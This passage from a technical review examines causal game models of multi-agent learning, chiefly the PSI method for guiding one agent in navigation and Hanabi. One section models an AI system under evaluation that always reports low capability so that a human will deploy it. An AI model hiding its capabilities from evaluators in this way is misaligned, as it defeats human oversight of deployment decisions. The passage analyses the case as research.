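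4. The agent's final layers combine the three results. In a method based on Q-values, they estimate the value of each action. In a policy-gradient method, they inform the critic.
5. After the team acts, the targeted agent's reward is the task reward plus the secondary reward. The learning algorithm uses it to update all parts of the agent together.

The operator can specify the connections in the graph network or let training determine them. The network's nodes are features of an observation, not decisions, so the connections do not form a relevance graph. The network may help the agent interpret its surroundings, but none of the five steps applies the s-reachability test.

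Each agent has its own network parameters, so teammates can adapt only by learning from what they observe and the rewards they receive. Agents on a team often share one network to learn faster, but then every update for the targeted agent would also directly change its teammates' policies.

Centralised training can weaken this separation. VDN, for example, adds the agents' individual value estimates and fits the sum to one team reward. If that reward includes U_sec, the teammates also learn to help with the secondary goal. This matters if teammates can make the goal easier, for instance by keeping out of the targeted agent's way, but not in the warehouse, where only A's own choice earns the bonus.

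The algorithm differs from the formal definition in several respects:

| | Definition | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance signal Z | Represents the outcome the operator wants | The secondary reward from the previous step |
| Output of the guidance function | A probability distribution over values of the new input | A vector of numbers |
| Where the output goes | Into the targeted agent's decision | Into its Q-values or its critic |
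| Other agents' response | An equilibrium of the changed game | Whatever they have learned so far |
| Quantity to maximise | Probability of the target utility u* | Expected total reward |

In policy-gradient methods, a separate network, the actor, chooses the actions, and the critic only evaluates them during training. If the guidance vector goes only to the critic, it affects how the agent learns but is not an input to its decisions. Nothing in the trained agent then corresponds to the arrow from D_pre to the decision.

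PSI also differs from the pre-policy interventions it is named after. In Hammond and colleagues' work, a pre-policy intervention on a decision replaces the relation by which the agent selects its decision rule. PSI leaves that relation alone, so the targeted agent still learns to maximise its reward. In their mechanised diagram, the added reward is an intervention on the parameters of the agent's utility. It affects the targeted agent's decision rule and, through that rule, those of its teammates.

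### Expected reward and the probability of success

The effect of PSI is defined as a change in the probability that the total utility equals u*. The training algorithm instead maximises the expected total reward and does not use u*.

The two aims agree if u* is the highest possible total and some guidance makes the team reach it every time. An average can equal the maximum only if every outcome does. When success is uncertain, the aims can conflict. Suppose an operator of the warehouse could choose between two kinds of guidance with these results:

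| | Both optimise space (18) | Both prioritise speed (10) | Choices differ (9) | Expected total | Chance of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance X | 50% | 0% | 50% | 13.5 | 50% |
| Guidance Y | 45% | 55% | 0% | 13.6 | 45% |

An algorithm that maximises expected reward would choose Y, although X has the larger effect according to the definition. Expected reward is probably the more sensible objective in most applications, since it accounts for how bad the failures are. But the theorem about the best intervention concerns the probability of u*, so it does not describe the intervention that maximises expected reward.

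Liu and colleagues try to connect the two with Bayes' rule:

P(σ | U_tot = u*, do(σ_pre)) ∝ P(U_tot = u* | σ) P(σ | do(σ_pre))

The left-hand side is the probability that the team was playing profile σ, given that it reached the target. They treat maximising this as a way to maximise the effect, but a profile can be almost certain given success even when success is rare. Suppose that, under some guidance, both companies optimise space 1% of the time and prioritise speed the other 99%. Whenever the total is 18, they must both have optimised space, so the left-hand side is 1 for that profile, but the probability of success is only 0.01. The operator wanted to raise the overall probability of reaching u*, which Bayes' rule divides out.

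### What the guidance function adds to a bonus

PSI gives the targeted agent both an extra reward and an extra input. In the warehouse game, the reward alone is enough, since any bonus above 2 for A leaves both companies optimising space as the only equilibrium. If the companies share the sum of their payoffs, a bonus above 1 is enough, because A's switch to space while B prioritises speed lowers the total only from 10 to 9. Neither case uses a guidance function, and adding one could not improve on this equilibrium.

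The input alone has much less effect. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) gives a test for whether an agent can ignore something it observes. An observation is ignorable if the agent's other observations and its own action block every path from it to the utilities that the decision can affect. Whatever the payoffs and the other agents' policies are, the agent then has an optimal decision rule that does not use the observation.

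In Liu and colleagues' diagram of their implementation, both Z and D_pre inform the targeted agent's decision, and Z also affects the agent's utility. The guidance function computes D_pre from Z and the agent's observation. Once the agent knows these, D_pre provides no further information about its reward, so D_pre is ignorable and the agent could in principle do equally well without the guidance function.

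An input that represents the goal would be useful if the goal changed. Suppose the operator wants the robots in the aisle to keep left on some days and right on others, and tells only A which side to use. A needs this message to know which side earns the bonus, but B has to choose a side without it. If the two sides are equally common and the bonus is large enough that A always follows the message, the robots block each other on half the days, unless B can watch A before choosing.

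In a rescue problem from Garrido-Merchán, the penalty for such failures determines whether private information is worth using. A victim is behind one of two doors, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. The team scores 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one, and it loses points if they split up. With a penalty of 2 for splitting up, following the signals scores 5.36 on average. With a penalty of 20, the average falls to −0.4, and the rescuers do better to ignore the signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0.

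If only one rescuer had a signal and the other always entered the same door, following the signal would earn 2 with the smaller penalty and −7 with the larger one. Guiding one agent has the same weakness when its teammates can neither see the guidance nor observe its effects in time.

A signal that every agent sees can help them coordinate better than guidance given to only one. Milch and Koller find that agents sometimes coordinate using an observation that affects nobody's payoff, and that removing it can eliminate the equilibrium they all prefer. In the aisle, a light that both robots see could show them which side to take, without any bonus.

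The guidance function might still help an agent learn, because its vector can make a useful pattern easier to find and the additional network gives the agent more capacity. This could matter when the bonus is too small to determine the outcome. Liu and colleagues list an "intrinsic reward ratio" of 0.2 or 0.6 for the navigation task and 0.02 or 0.035 for Hanabi. If this is the weight on the secondary reward, as the name suggests, a Hanabi player loses at most 0.035 points by not giving a hint that the operator wants, while a correctly played card earns a full point. In the warehouse game, a bonus of 0.035 would reduce the share of random starting points that lead to the worse equilibrium only from 32% to about 31.4%.

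Small rewards can add up over many turns, and they can determine the choice between conventions that score equally well. A bonus can also move agents out of a bad equilibrium without making the new action best in every case. In the aisle game with the option to wait, if both robots are waiting, a bonus of 3 is enough to move A, since A gets 3 by keeping left and 2 by waiting. B then does best to keep left too, and the team earns 10. For A to prefer left whatever B did, the bonus would have to be more than 110.

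Whether A discovers this depends on how much B explores. If B usually waits but takes a random action with probability ε, A expects 3 − 30ε from keeping left and about 2 − 1.3ε from waiting. Keeping left is better only if ε is below about 3.5%. A guidance function that helped A try the left side at the right time, or estimate its value sooner, could speed up the change, but the change is worthwhile only because of the bonus. To measure the guidance function's effect separately, an experimenter has to train a team with the same bonus but no guidance function, as Liu and colleagues do in their experiments.

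## Experiments in navigation and in the card game Hanabi

Liu and colleagues test PSI in two simulated cooperative tasks. In one, three agents move at the same time and try to cover three landmarks. The other is Hanabi, where players take turns. In both, they compare guided teams with unguided teams and with teams that get the same bonus but no guidance function.

### Three agents and three landmarks

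The navigation task, Simple Spread, comes from a standard collection, the Multi-Agent Particle Environment. Three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. There are six ways to assign the agents to the landmarks, and once every landmark is covered, no agent gains by leaving its place. The difficulty is agreeing on an assignment, since two agents may head for the same landmark.

In the first version of the experiment, the targeted agent's secondary reward is minus its distance from one fixed landmark, the first in its list of observations. That landmark starts in a random place, so its position in the list doesn't indicate where it is. Two of the six assignments of agents to landmarks send the targeted agent there. This goal can conflict with the task, because the first landmark may be far from the targeted agent and close to a teammate. But if teammates learn that one agent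 always takes the first landmark, they only have to divide the other two between them, and this benefit may outweigh the extra distance.

In the second version, the target is the landmark farthest from the two teammates. If d₁(l) and d₂(l) are the teammates' distances from landmark l, the target is

l* = the landmark with the largest value of min(d₁(l), d₂(l))

and the secondary reward is minus the targeted agent's distance from l*. For example, suppose the teammates are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the landmarks are at (1, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3). The first two landmarks are each 1 unit from the nearest teammate and the third is about 3.6 units away, so the third is the target. A targeted agent at (2, 1) then gets a secondary reward of −2.

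The second goal is close to what a good team would do anyway. Liu and colleagues observe that unguided agents got better at it during training, but not at the fixed-landmark goal. The fixed-landmark goal is therefore the better test of whether an arbitrary habit in one agent helps the others coordinate.

### Hanabi and its conventions

In Hanabi, a team of two to five players builds five piles of cards, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5, for 50 cards in total. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player does one of the following:

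- **Hint:** spend one of the team's shared tokens to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain colour or rank.
- **Discard:** throw away a card, which recovers a token, and draw another.
- **Play:** try to add a card to its pile. If it doesn't fit, the team loses the card and one of its shared lives. A team that runs out of lives scores 0.

The score is the sum of the highest cards on the five piles, so the maximum is 25.

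Because hints are scarce, experienced players agree on conventions that make each one mean more. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) describes a common one, in which a hint about a card also means that the card is playable now. Players can then no longer hint that a card is red when it is not yet playable, so the convention helps only if they would rarely have wanted to give such hints. Good conventions can be very effective. According to *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020), programs that encode information for the whole table in each hint average more than 24 points with four or five players.

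A convention works only if the partner knows it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) analyses a standard Hanabi tactic, the finesse, to show how much a player's conclusions depend on knowing the other player's strategy. The firm in the job market has the same problem when it interprets a degree. Guiding one Hanabi player towards a convention can therefore raise the score both because that player's own moves may improve and because the partner may learn to interpret them.

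Liu and colleagues use two conventions. "5 Save" protects the 5s, because each colour has only one, and losing it lowers the highest possible score by a point. "The Chop" makes discards predictable by specifying that players should discard the newest card that nobody has given a hint about.

| Convention | What the targeted player does | Secondary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Save | Gives a hint while a teammate holds a 5 without a hint, but indicates neither rank 5 nor the colour of such a 5 | −1 |
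| 5 Save | Anything else | 0 |
| The Chop | Discards a card other than the chop card | −2 |
| The Chop | Discards although every card in hand has a hint | −1 |
| The Chop | Anything else | 0 |

Both rewards only punish violations, so they measure compliance imperfectly. A player who never gives a hint gets a perfect score on 5 Save without saving any 5s, and a player who never discards gets a perfect score on The Chop. The situation that 5 Save covers is common, because in the two-player game, with five-card hands, the partner starts with at least one 5 in about 42% of deals. The targeted player can then avoid the penalty by hinting at the 5, but also by discarding or playing a card. A more direct measure would be how often the player hints at an unprotected 5 when it has the chance.

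### Algorithms and measurements

Liu and colleagues add PSI to several existing learning algorithms. IPPO and MAPPO are versions of PPO, a common policy-gradient method. IPPO uses independent learners, and MAPPO uses a central critic. They also add PSI to PQN, a simplified form of deep Q-learning, which they run with independent learners (PQN-IQL) and with VDN (PQN-VDN).

| | Navigation | Two-player Hanabi |
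|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | independent Q-learning | IPPO, PQN-IQL |
| Centralised training | VDN, QMIX | MAPPO, PQN-VDN |
| Training length for these algorithms | 2 million steps | 1 billion steps |
| Time per run | 5 minutes | about an hour |

They measure the task return, which is the total reward for the task, and the secondary return, which is the total secondary reward. Each result is the mean of five training runs with different random seeds, with a 95% confidence interval. They present the results as learning curves and describe most of the differences in words.

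A standard 95% interval for five runs extends about 1.24 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so five runs are enough to detect large differences but not modest ones. The mean can also hide which convention each team settles on, which is the outcome that matters most for equilibrium selection. If four teams settle on a good convention and one on a bad convention, the average score falls between the two and doesn't represent any team's result.

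### Guided and unguided teams

In both tasks, guided teams achieved higher task returns than unguided ones. In navigation, independent Q-learners with PSI did about as well as VDN, which trains centrally. In Hanabi, independent learners with PSI matched or outperformed centralised training. If an operator can't train a team centrally, guiding one agent may make up for some of the lost performance.

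PSI uses a separate neural network for each agent. With the farthest-landmark goal and with The Chop, guided teams generally did much better than unguided teams with separate networks, but often only about as well as unguided teams whose agents shared one network. An operator who can let the agents share a network may thus get similar task performance without guidance. With The Chop, PSI's advantage over unguided teams with separate networks was smaller when IPPO was the base algorithm.

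Liu and colleagues take the success of independent learners as confirmation of their analysis of relevance graphs, in which guidance removes the cycle between the agents' decisions. But other explanations fit the results at least as well. PSI also helped centrally trained teams, which by the paper's account already have a way to deal with cycles. Liu and colleagues also assign acyclic graphs to every guided method they test, including the same bonus without a guidance function and the methods that guide all agents. These methods performed differently, so the graphs do not predict which kind of guidance works best. The independent learners may have improved simply because the bonus made one agent settle first, as in the warehouse game.

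### The same bonus without the guidance function

To isolate the guidance function's effect, Liu and colleagues trained teams whose targeted agent received the same secondary reward but had no guidance function. Both kinds of team achieved high secondary returns, so the secondary reward alone was enough to teach the targeted agent its secondary goal. Teams with only the secondary reward also had higher task returns than unguided teams, and teams with the guidance function had notably higher task returns still.

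Liu and colleagues conclude that the guidance function helps the agent pursue the secondary goal without forgetting the task. They may be right, but the advantage could also come from network size, because the function gives the targeted agent an extra neural network, with hidden layers of 64 units in navigation and 128 to 512 in Hanabi. A further control could keep the extra network but feed it a constant instead of the previous step's secondary reward. If the advantage remained, it would come from the network's size rather than the guidance.

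### Guiding one agent or all of them

The most direct test of whether guiding one agent is enough compares ordinary PSI with a global version, which gives every agent a guidance function and the same kind of secondary goal. In two-player Hanabi, the two versions achieved broadly similar task returns. Guiding the second player therefore added little to the score, which supports the method's main practical claim.

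With several base algorithms, the single guided player also followed the convention better than the average player did when both had guidance. This comparison leaves out the unguided partner, so it reveals little about the team. Suppose one guided player gets penalties of 1 per game and its unguided partner would get 6 on the same scale, while two guided players get 2 each. The single guided player does better than the average of the other pair, but its team's total is 7 instead of 4. An operator who wants the whole team to follow a convention should compare the team totals.

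With four players, Liu and colleagues report a much clearer advantage for guiding one agent. PSI scored significantly higher than both unguided teams and the global version, though they tested only one base algorithm, PQN-VDN. It is also unclear whether the global version guided all four players, because the option that switches it on in their published code is called "intervene_two_agents", a name that fits a two-player game.

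Liu and colleagues also compare PSI with two methods by other researchers that give every agent an additional reward. LIIR learns a separate reward for each agent, and LAIES rewards agents for affecting their surroundings. PSI achieved higher task returns than both methods in navigation and Hanabi. They suggest that it is hard to give several agents useful goals at once without creating conflicts.

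PSI differs from LIIR and LAIES in more than the number of agents it guides, though. It uses the operator's knowledge of a good convention or a sensible landmark, which the other two methods do not have. PSI's advantage could therefore come from the quality of the advice rather than from giving it to only one agent. Comparing PSI with its global version avoids this problem, because the global version gives the same advice to every agent. In two-player Hanabi, the two versions had similar task returns.

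LAIES also had particular disadvantages. Its full version rewards both individual agents and the team, but Liu and colleagues used only the individual part. They left out the team part because it needs the agents' joint actions during training, which they say the other methods do not use. That restriction is reasonable for independent learners but less convincing for VDN, which already adds up the values of all the agents' chosen actions when it trains. Moreover, LAIES was designed for tasks with rare rewards, whereas a Hanabi team earns points throughout the game. In navigation, the landmarks do not move, so an agent can change little in its surroundings.

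### Which agent to guide

Liu and colleagues chose the targeted agent by hand and kept it fixed in each experiment. This makes the comparisons easier to control, but in most of the tests the agents start with the same abilities, so the results provide little evidence about how to choose among agents that differ.

One experiment compared guiding different agents. It used a version of the navigation task with independent Q-learners, in which one agent was five times as fast as the other two, with an acceleration setting of 25 instead of 5. Guiding one of the normal agents led to a somewhat higher task return than guiding the fast one.

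Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the two slower agents have the most trouble coordinating with each other, so making one of them more predictable helps more than guiding the fast agent. It may also be that the fast agent is most useful when it stays flexible. It can wait to see where the slower agents are going and still reach the remaining landmark in time, so tying it to a landmark early would waste its speed. Changing the agents' speeds could separate the two explanations. If all three agents were fast, the first explanation would still predict a benefit from guiding an agent whose teammates struggle to coordinate, while under the second, the loss of flexibility would matter less.

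Either way, the most capable agent was not the best one to guide here. A fast agent has more control over its own future position, so it would probably have scored highest on a measure of empowerment over its own future. The result is slight evidence for choosing an agent by its effect on its teammates' coordination rather than by its own empowerment.

### Noisy observations

In Hanabi, the agents' observations include estimates of which cards they hold. Liu and colleagues added random noise to these estimates to imitate faulty sensors. They used The Chop and one base algorithm, PQN-VDN, and compared guided teams with unguided teams that had either shared or separate networks.

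| When the noise was present | Amount of noise | Task return with PSI | Secondary return with PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | 0.2 | generally higher than without guidance | still high |
| Training only | 0.05 | higher than without guidance | similar to unguided agents with separate networks |
| Testing only | 0.02 | similar to unguided agents with a shared network | no significant advantage over unguided agents with separate networks |

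PSI thus lost its advantage on the secondary goal in two of the three conditions, both of which had different noise levels in training and testing. The amount of noise does not explain the losses, since the guided agent followed the convention best in the condition with the most noise. An agent that trains with noise may learn to allow for it, then misjudge the situation when the noise disappears. For an operator, the worrying case is noise that appears only after training, because a level of 0.02 was enough to remove the advantage. Since Liu and colleagues used a different amount of noise in each condition, the experiment can't show how quickly performance declines as noise increases.

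In the middle row, where noise was present only in training, guided teams still scored higher on the task, although the targeted player followed the convention no better than unguided players with separate networks. Better compliance during testing cannot explain that advantage. The guidance may have led the team to a better way of playing earlier in training, or the extra network may have helped the targeted player directly.

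### Whether the teams reached the preferred equilibrium

Liu and colleagues treat a human convention in Hanabi as a preferred Nash equilibrium. They call the high, stable secondary return of guided teams "strong evidence" that the agents converged to that equilibrium. They suggest that unguided teams, which had low secondary returns, are probably stuck in inferior equilibria.

The first claim goes beyond what they measured. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, describes conventions as constraints on a policy. The Chop specifies which card to discard, but not when to discard, what to hint or how to respond to hints. Many policy profiles satisfy that constraint, and most of them are not equilibria. A high secondary return shows that the targeted player learned to avoid penalties, as its reward trained it to do. Because the secondary reward depends only on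 that player's actions, a high return doesn't show that the partner understands the convention.

The second claim has a similar weakness. A low secondary return means that a team does not follow the operator's convention, but the team may have found another that works just as well. Unguided teams with shared networks often had task returns comparable to those of guided teams.

Liu and colleagues do not report a test for equilibrium, which would require measuring how much each player could gain by changing its policy alone. An experimenter could freeze the partner's policy after training, keep training the targeted player against it, and measure how much the targeted player's reward improves, then repeat the test with the roles reversed. If neither player improved much, the team would be close to an equilibrium, at least as far as the learning algorithm could find improvements. Such a test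 should be feasible, since a training run takes about an hour and the code is public.

The experiments estimate the effect of guidance on average returns. This is a causal comparison, because the experimenters decide which teams receive guidance and let all the agents learn under each condition. But it is not the causal effect as the paper defines it. Estimating that would require choosing a target u*, such as 25 points with no penalties, and comparing how often guided and unguided teams reach it. Five runs would also give only a rough estimate of how often training ends in the preferred equilibrium. Even if all five guided teams reached it, the true probability could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence.

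The experiments also don't separate the targeted agent's contribution from that of its teammates. In the warehouse game, most of the benefit of committing company A came from B's response. To check for the same pattern in Hanabi, an experimenter could pair a guided player with an unfamiliar partner from an unguided team. A large drop in the score would suggest that the original partner had adapted to the guided player. The experimenter could also pair guided players with partners from other guided runs, who should play well with them if they had all learned the same convention. *The Hanabi Challenge* distinguishes playing with unfamiliar partners from playing with the team one trained with, and points out that people routinely do both.

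The secondary reward stays in place throughout training, so the results don't show whether the convention is part of an equilibrium of the original game or would fade once that reward was removed.

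## What the diagram assumes and how it can be learned

An effect computed from a diagram is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. Liu and colleagues say a limitation of PSI is that the analyst must know the structure completely or model it precisely, which can be hard in realistic settings. The analyst can be wrong about what agents see, what they believe about the game, what they remember, or how well they choose.

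### One missing arrow

A single information arrow can matter a lot, for example when the follower in Mishra and colleagues' leader-follower game can see the leader's action but the analyst leaves out the arrow that represents this. The follower's best response to top is left, which gives the leader 2, and its best response to bottom is right, which gives the leader 3.

In the analyst's diagram, each decision depends on the other, and the only equilibrium is top and left. In the real game, the follower's best rule is to play left after top and right after bottom. This rule is best whatever the leader's policy, so the follower's decision doesn't depend on the leader's, and the relevance graph has no cycle. If we discard empty threats, the leader plays bottom and gets 3.

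| Leader's payoff | Analyst's diagram | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2 | 3 |
| Secret commitment to bottom | 1 | 3 |
| Open commitment to bottom | 3 | 3 |
| Open commitment to play top two thirds of the time | 3.67 | 2.33 |

The analyst would recommend the randomised commitment and expect it to raise the leader's payoff by 1.67. It would actually lower that payoff by 0.67, because a follower who sees top always plays left. Omitting the arrow changes both the baseline and the response, and here it reverses the sign of the effect.

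### Finding decisions and payoffs by experiment

An analyst who doubts a diagram can test it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

The simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, and the mouse learns of this, it will go left.

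The method starts with a list of variables and their mechanisms, without labels for decisions or utilities:

1. **Find the arrows.** The experimenter holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one and checks whether the other responds. The mouse's decision rule responds both to how slippery the ice is and to where the cheese usually is.
2. **Separate ends from means.** The experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position and changes the ice again. The mouse's rule no longer responds, so position matters to the mouse only as a way to get cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model that could explain the mouse's interest in it.
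3. **Check that behaviour adapts because of its consequences.** The experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The rule then stops responding to the cheese's location too.
4. **Label the variables.** An arrow between mechanisms that passes both tests runs from a utility to a decision. Decisions and utilities that such arrows link, directly or through one another, belong to one agent.

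Kenton and colleagues prove that this method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Agents must play best responses after every change, even in situations that never arise, and must break ties consistently. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its parents in any way. Only decisions may adapt for the sake of their consequences. Each agent's decisions must affect its own utilities, and no two agents may be linked through a utility.

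The agents must also have a chance to respond to each change. For a learning agent, the change has to stay in place over many episodes until behaviour settles. A trained policy that no longer learns doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues generally treat the training process as the agent, rather than the finished policy. Each experiment may therefore need a new training run. The job market example has five variables and five mechanisms, which gives 90 ordered pairs to test, each under many settings of the other eight.

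A much easier, partial test would be to fix a teammate's policy, train the targeted agent with it, and then repeat the training with a different policy for the teammate. If the targeted agent learns a different rule, its decision depends on the teammate's. This would check Liu and colleagues' claim that guidance removes the cycle in the relevance graph, at least for the rewards they use.

When a human and a robot share a utility, as in the teams PSI is for, the full method wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Giving one member a secondary reward wouldn't prevent this, because the task reward would still link everyone's decisions. But an operator usually knows which robot makes which decision and can correct the error by hand.

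A harder case is an agent whose action affects only another agent's payoff. If the other agent's policy is held fixed, this agent can't change its own payoff, so the method labels its decision as a chance variable. But its policy may still affect its own payoff by changing the other agent's policy, which is how the leader gains from committing openly.

The labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position is labelled as the utility instead. A model can also omit dependencies between mechanisms. For example, one proposal would reward a recommender system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. According to an earlier analysis of the proposal's diagram, the system would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the developers fit the click predictor to past behaviour,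 the predictor depends on how users react to recommendations, and so the system's policy does too. The original diagram doesn't show this path.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) goes further and uses an agent's choices to estimate numerical values. Its algorithm applies one intervention with probability q and another otherwise, then estimates the q at which the agent's optimal decision switches. In the warehouse example, if company B switches to choosing space once A chooses it more than 40% of the time, B's loss from choosing space alone must be two thirds of its gain from matching A. The switching point would be hard to locate if the agent often chose badly.

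### Learning the environment and joining models

PSI's graph network learns connections between observed features, but it doesn't replace these experiments. Liu and colleagues don't change a mechanism to see which connections remain, and they don't show that the connections match the arrows in the game's diagram. They leave learning the diagram from data to future work.

Ghosh and colleagues come closer, but they recover a different part of the diagram from Kenton and colleagues, who change the environment to learn how the agents respond. Ghosh and colleagues randomise some of the agents' actions and learn how the environment responds. Their method can therefore recover arrows into the next state, but not what each agent wants or how it would change its policy.

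Randomising several agents independently takes a lot of data. If σ is the share of actions that the experimenter randomises, N the number of samples and n the number of agents, the error bound is proportional to

1 / √(N σⁿ)

Going from two agents to four thus requires four times as many samples for the same bound at σ = 0.5, and a hundred times as many at σ = 0.1. Ghosh and colleagues prove this result only for environments with finitely many states and actions. They also advise against taking uniformly random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer.

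In their tests of 1,240 trained models, using a graph learned from the data did not improve predictions when the amount of randomisation was the same and the full state was visible. The graph helped when agents saw only part of the state or when the layout changed, but a corrupted graph was worse than none. In a task where a door opened three steps after an agent toggled it, the search found none of the true mechanism when it covered fewer than three past steps, and about 60% of it when it covered enough.

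Alternatively, an analyst can build a large diagram from smaller ones that are easier to check. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, join models at shared "bridge" variables. In their example, a consumer spends money in two periods, and savings are the bridge between them. An analyst can solve the later period first, once for each amount of savings, if the later decisions and what the consumer knows when making them block every path from savings to the later payoffs. With 1,000 policies in each period and 10 possible amounts of savings, this takes about 11,000 evaluations instead of a million.

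If high spending in the first period makes the consumer harder to please in the second, savings alone no longer connect the two periods, and the diagram must also connect past spending to the second period. An analyst who overlooked this would again leave an arrow out of the diagram.

Benthall and Lujan's models have only one decision-maker, and hidden information would make them harder to extend to several. If an analyst split the job market into a worker's part and a firm's part, temperament would be on the bridge between the two parts, along with education, because it affects the firm's payoff. The firm doesn't see temperament, so the path through it stays open and the analyst can't solve the firm's part first.

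### Agents who disagree about the game

Even a correct diagram can give wrong predictions if the agents model the game differently. Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, build networks in which each node is a MAID representing one way an agent might see the game. An agent can be uncertain which of these models another agent uses, and the models can refer to each other in a loop.

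In one of their examples, two baseball managers receive public advice from experts. Each believes that the other will follow the advice with probability 0.7 and play a best response with probability 0.3. Similar beliefs would hurt the companies in the warehouse. Suppose each company is 70% sure that the other prioritises speed out of habit. Each then expects the other to optimise space at most 30% of the time, which is below the 40% needed to make space worthwhile, so both choose speed even if neither has the habit. The equilibrium in which both optimise space still exists in an ordinary MAID, but these companies won't play it until someone corrects their beliefs.

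Gal and Pfeffer also distinguish an agent's best strategy, given its beliefs, from the one it actually follows. An analyst can convert their networks into ordinary MAIDs or into Bayesian games, the standard economic model of private information, although the Bayesian game may be exponentially larger.

According to Foxabbott and colleagues, these networks assume a common prior, so agents' beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Their example of an AI system under evaluation can't satisfy this assumption, because the system is certain of the wrong game while the human is certain of the real one. Any common prior would have to give the real game a probability of 0 to account for the system's certainty, and the human then couldn't be certain of that game.

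The example also shows that changing an agent's belief can be a useful intervention. The system is highly capable with probability 0.1. It gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise, while the human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. Because the system always reports low capability, the human deploys it only 90% of the time, and the average payoffs are 0.8 for the system and 0.9 for the human. If somebody convinced the system that the human sees the truth, it would report honestly and both would get 1, without any change to the real game.

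A Nash equilibrium is a poor guide here because it leaves part of the human's policy unconstrained. The human knows that the game the system believes in isn't real, so any rule for playing it, even a random one, counts as a best response. But the system thinks that everyone believes in that game, so it has no reason to expect the human to play randomly.

Foxabbott and colleagues' remedy is to solve the deepest layer of beliefs first, which requires an assumption about where the layers end. They suppose the system thinks the human expects honest reports. The system then predicts that the human will deploy it only after a low report, so it always reports a low level. If the system instead thought the human expected random reports, it would have no reason to lie. It would predict deployment after any report, since deploying would earn the human 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average.

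### Agents that forget

Forgetting can leave a game with no equilibrium in decision rules, and therefore no baseline for measuring the effect of an intervention. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a version of matching pennies. Bob submits heads or tails in advance and confirms his choice on the day, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two choices differ, he loses. If they agree, suppose he wins when they match Alice's choice.

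Let a be the probability that Alice plays heads, and x and y the probabilities that Bob chooses heads the first and second time. His chance of winning is

axy + (1 − a)(1 − x)(1 − y)

If a is above 1/2, Bob does best to choose heads both times, and if it is below 1/2, tails both times. At 1/2, either plan wins half the time. Randomising each choice separately does worse, because the two choices may differ; if he flips a fair coin each time, he wins only a quarter of the time. Bob therefore always has a predictable best response. Alice responds by playing the other side, which makes Bob want to switch, so no pair of decision rules is stable.

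Bob could solve the problem by flipping one coin in advance and following it both times, which is a mixed policy. He could also write himself a note of his first choice, which adds an arrow from that choice to his second and lets him randomise once and copy the result.

Planning ahead doesn't always help. Fox and colleagues also discuss an absent-minded driver who can't tell which of two motorway exits is ahead, or whether one has already gone by. The first exit pays 0, the second pays 4, and driving on past both pays 1. A driver who leaves at each exit with probability x expects

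4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = (1 − x)(1 + 3x)

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at x = 1/3, while always driving on earns 1 and always leaving earns 0. Flipping a coin before the journey would only select one of those two plans, so the expected payoff can't exceed 1.

Fox and colleagues point out that stationary policies in Markov games have the same form, because the agent uses one rule at every step. They note that some infinite games have no equilibrium in such policies. A finite game with a fully shared reward always has an equilibrium, because the team's best decision rules are one. Adding a secondary reward preserves this guarantee if that reward depends only on the targeted agent's own rules. If teammates can affect it, the same argument no longer shows that an equilibrium exists.

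Even when an equilibrium exists, it can be hard to find or check. Fox and colleagues prove that deciding whether an agent can earn more than a given amount is NP^PP-complete. Roughly, this means searching an exponential number of policies and doing a hard probability calculation for each. If the graph is close enough to a tree, the probabilities become easy to compute, but the problem is still NP-complete. Deciding whether any equilibrium in decision rules exists is NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can always decide this in polynomial time.

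If the relevance graph has no cycles, each decision has few parents, and best responses are easy to compute, an analyst can find a pure-strategy equilibrium in polynomial time. This would be an advantage of PSI if guidance did remove the cycles.

An outside mediator can help agents reach outcomes they couldn't reach alone. In Fox and colleagues' version of the job market, the worker sends one of two free signals. The firm gets 6 if it rejects the worker, 10 if it hires a hard-working one and 0 if it hires a lazy one. Without a mediator, the firm learns nothing from the signals, so it rejects everyone. A mediator who knows the worker's temperament could pick a signal at random, reveal it only to a hard-working worker, and tell the firm to hire if the worker sends it. A lazy worker guesses right half the time, so two thirds of the workers who send the chosen signal are hard-working, and hiring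 them earns the firm 6.67 on average. Across all workers, the worker's average payoff rises from 0 to 3.5 and the firm's from 6 to 6.5, although the mediator doesn't change the payoff for any outcome.

### Agents that adapt imperfectly

Most of the effects computed so far assume that the other agents find a best response. Hammond and colleagues allow other assumptions, but the analyst still has to choose one. To see how much depends on the choice, suppose both warehouse companies prioritise speed and an operator openly commits A to space. If B adapts with probability λ and otherwise keeps its old policy, the expected total is 18λ + 9(1 − λ), and the effect is

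9λ − 1

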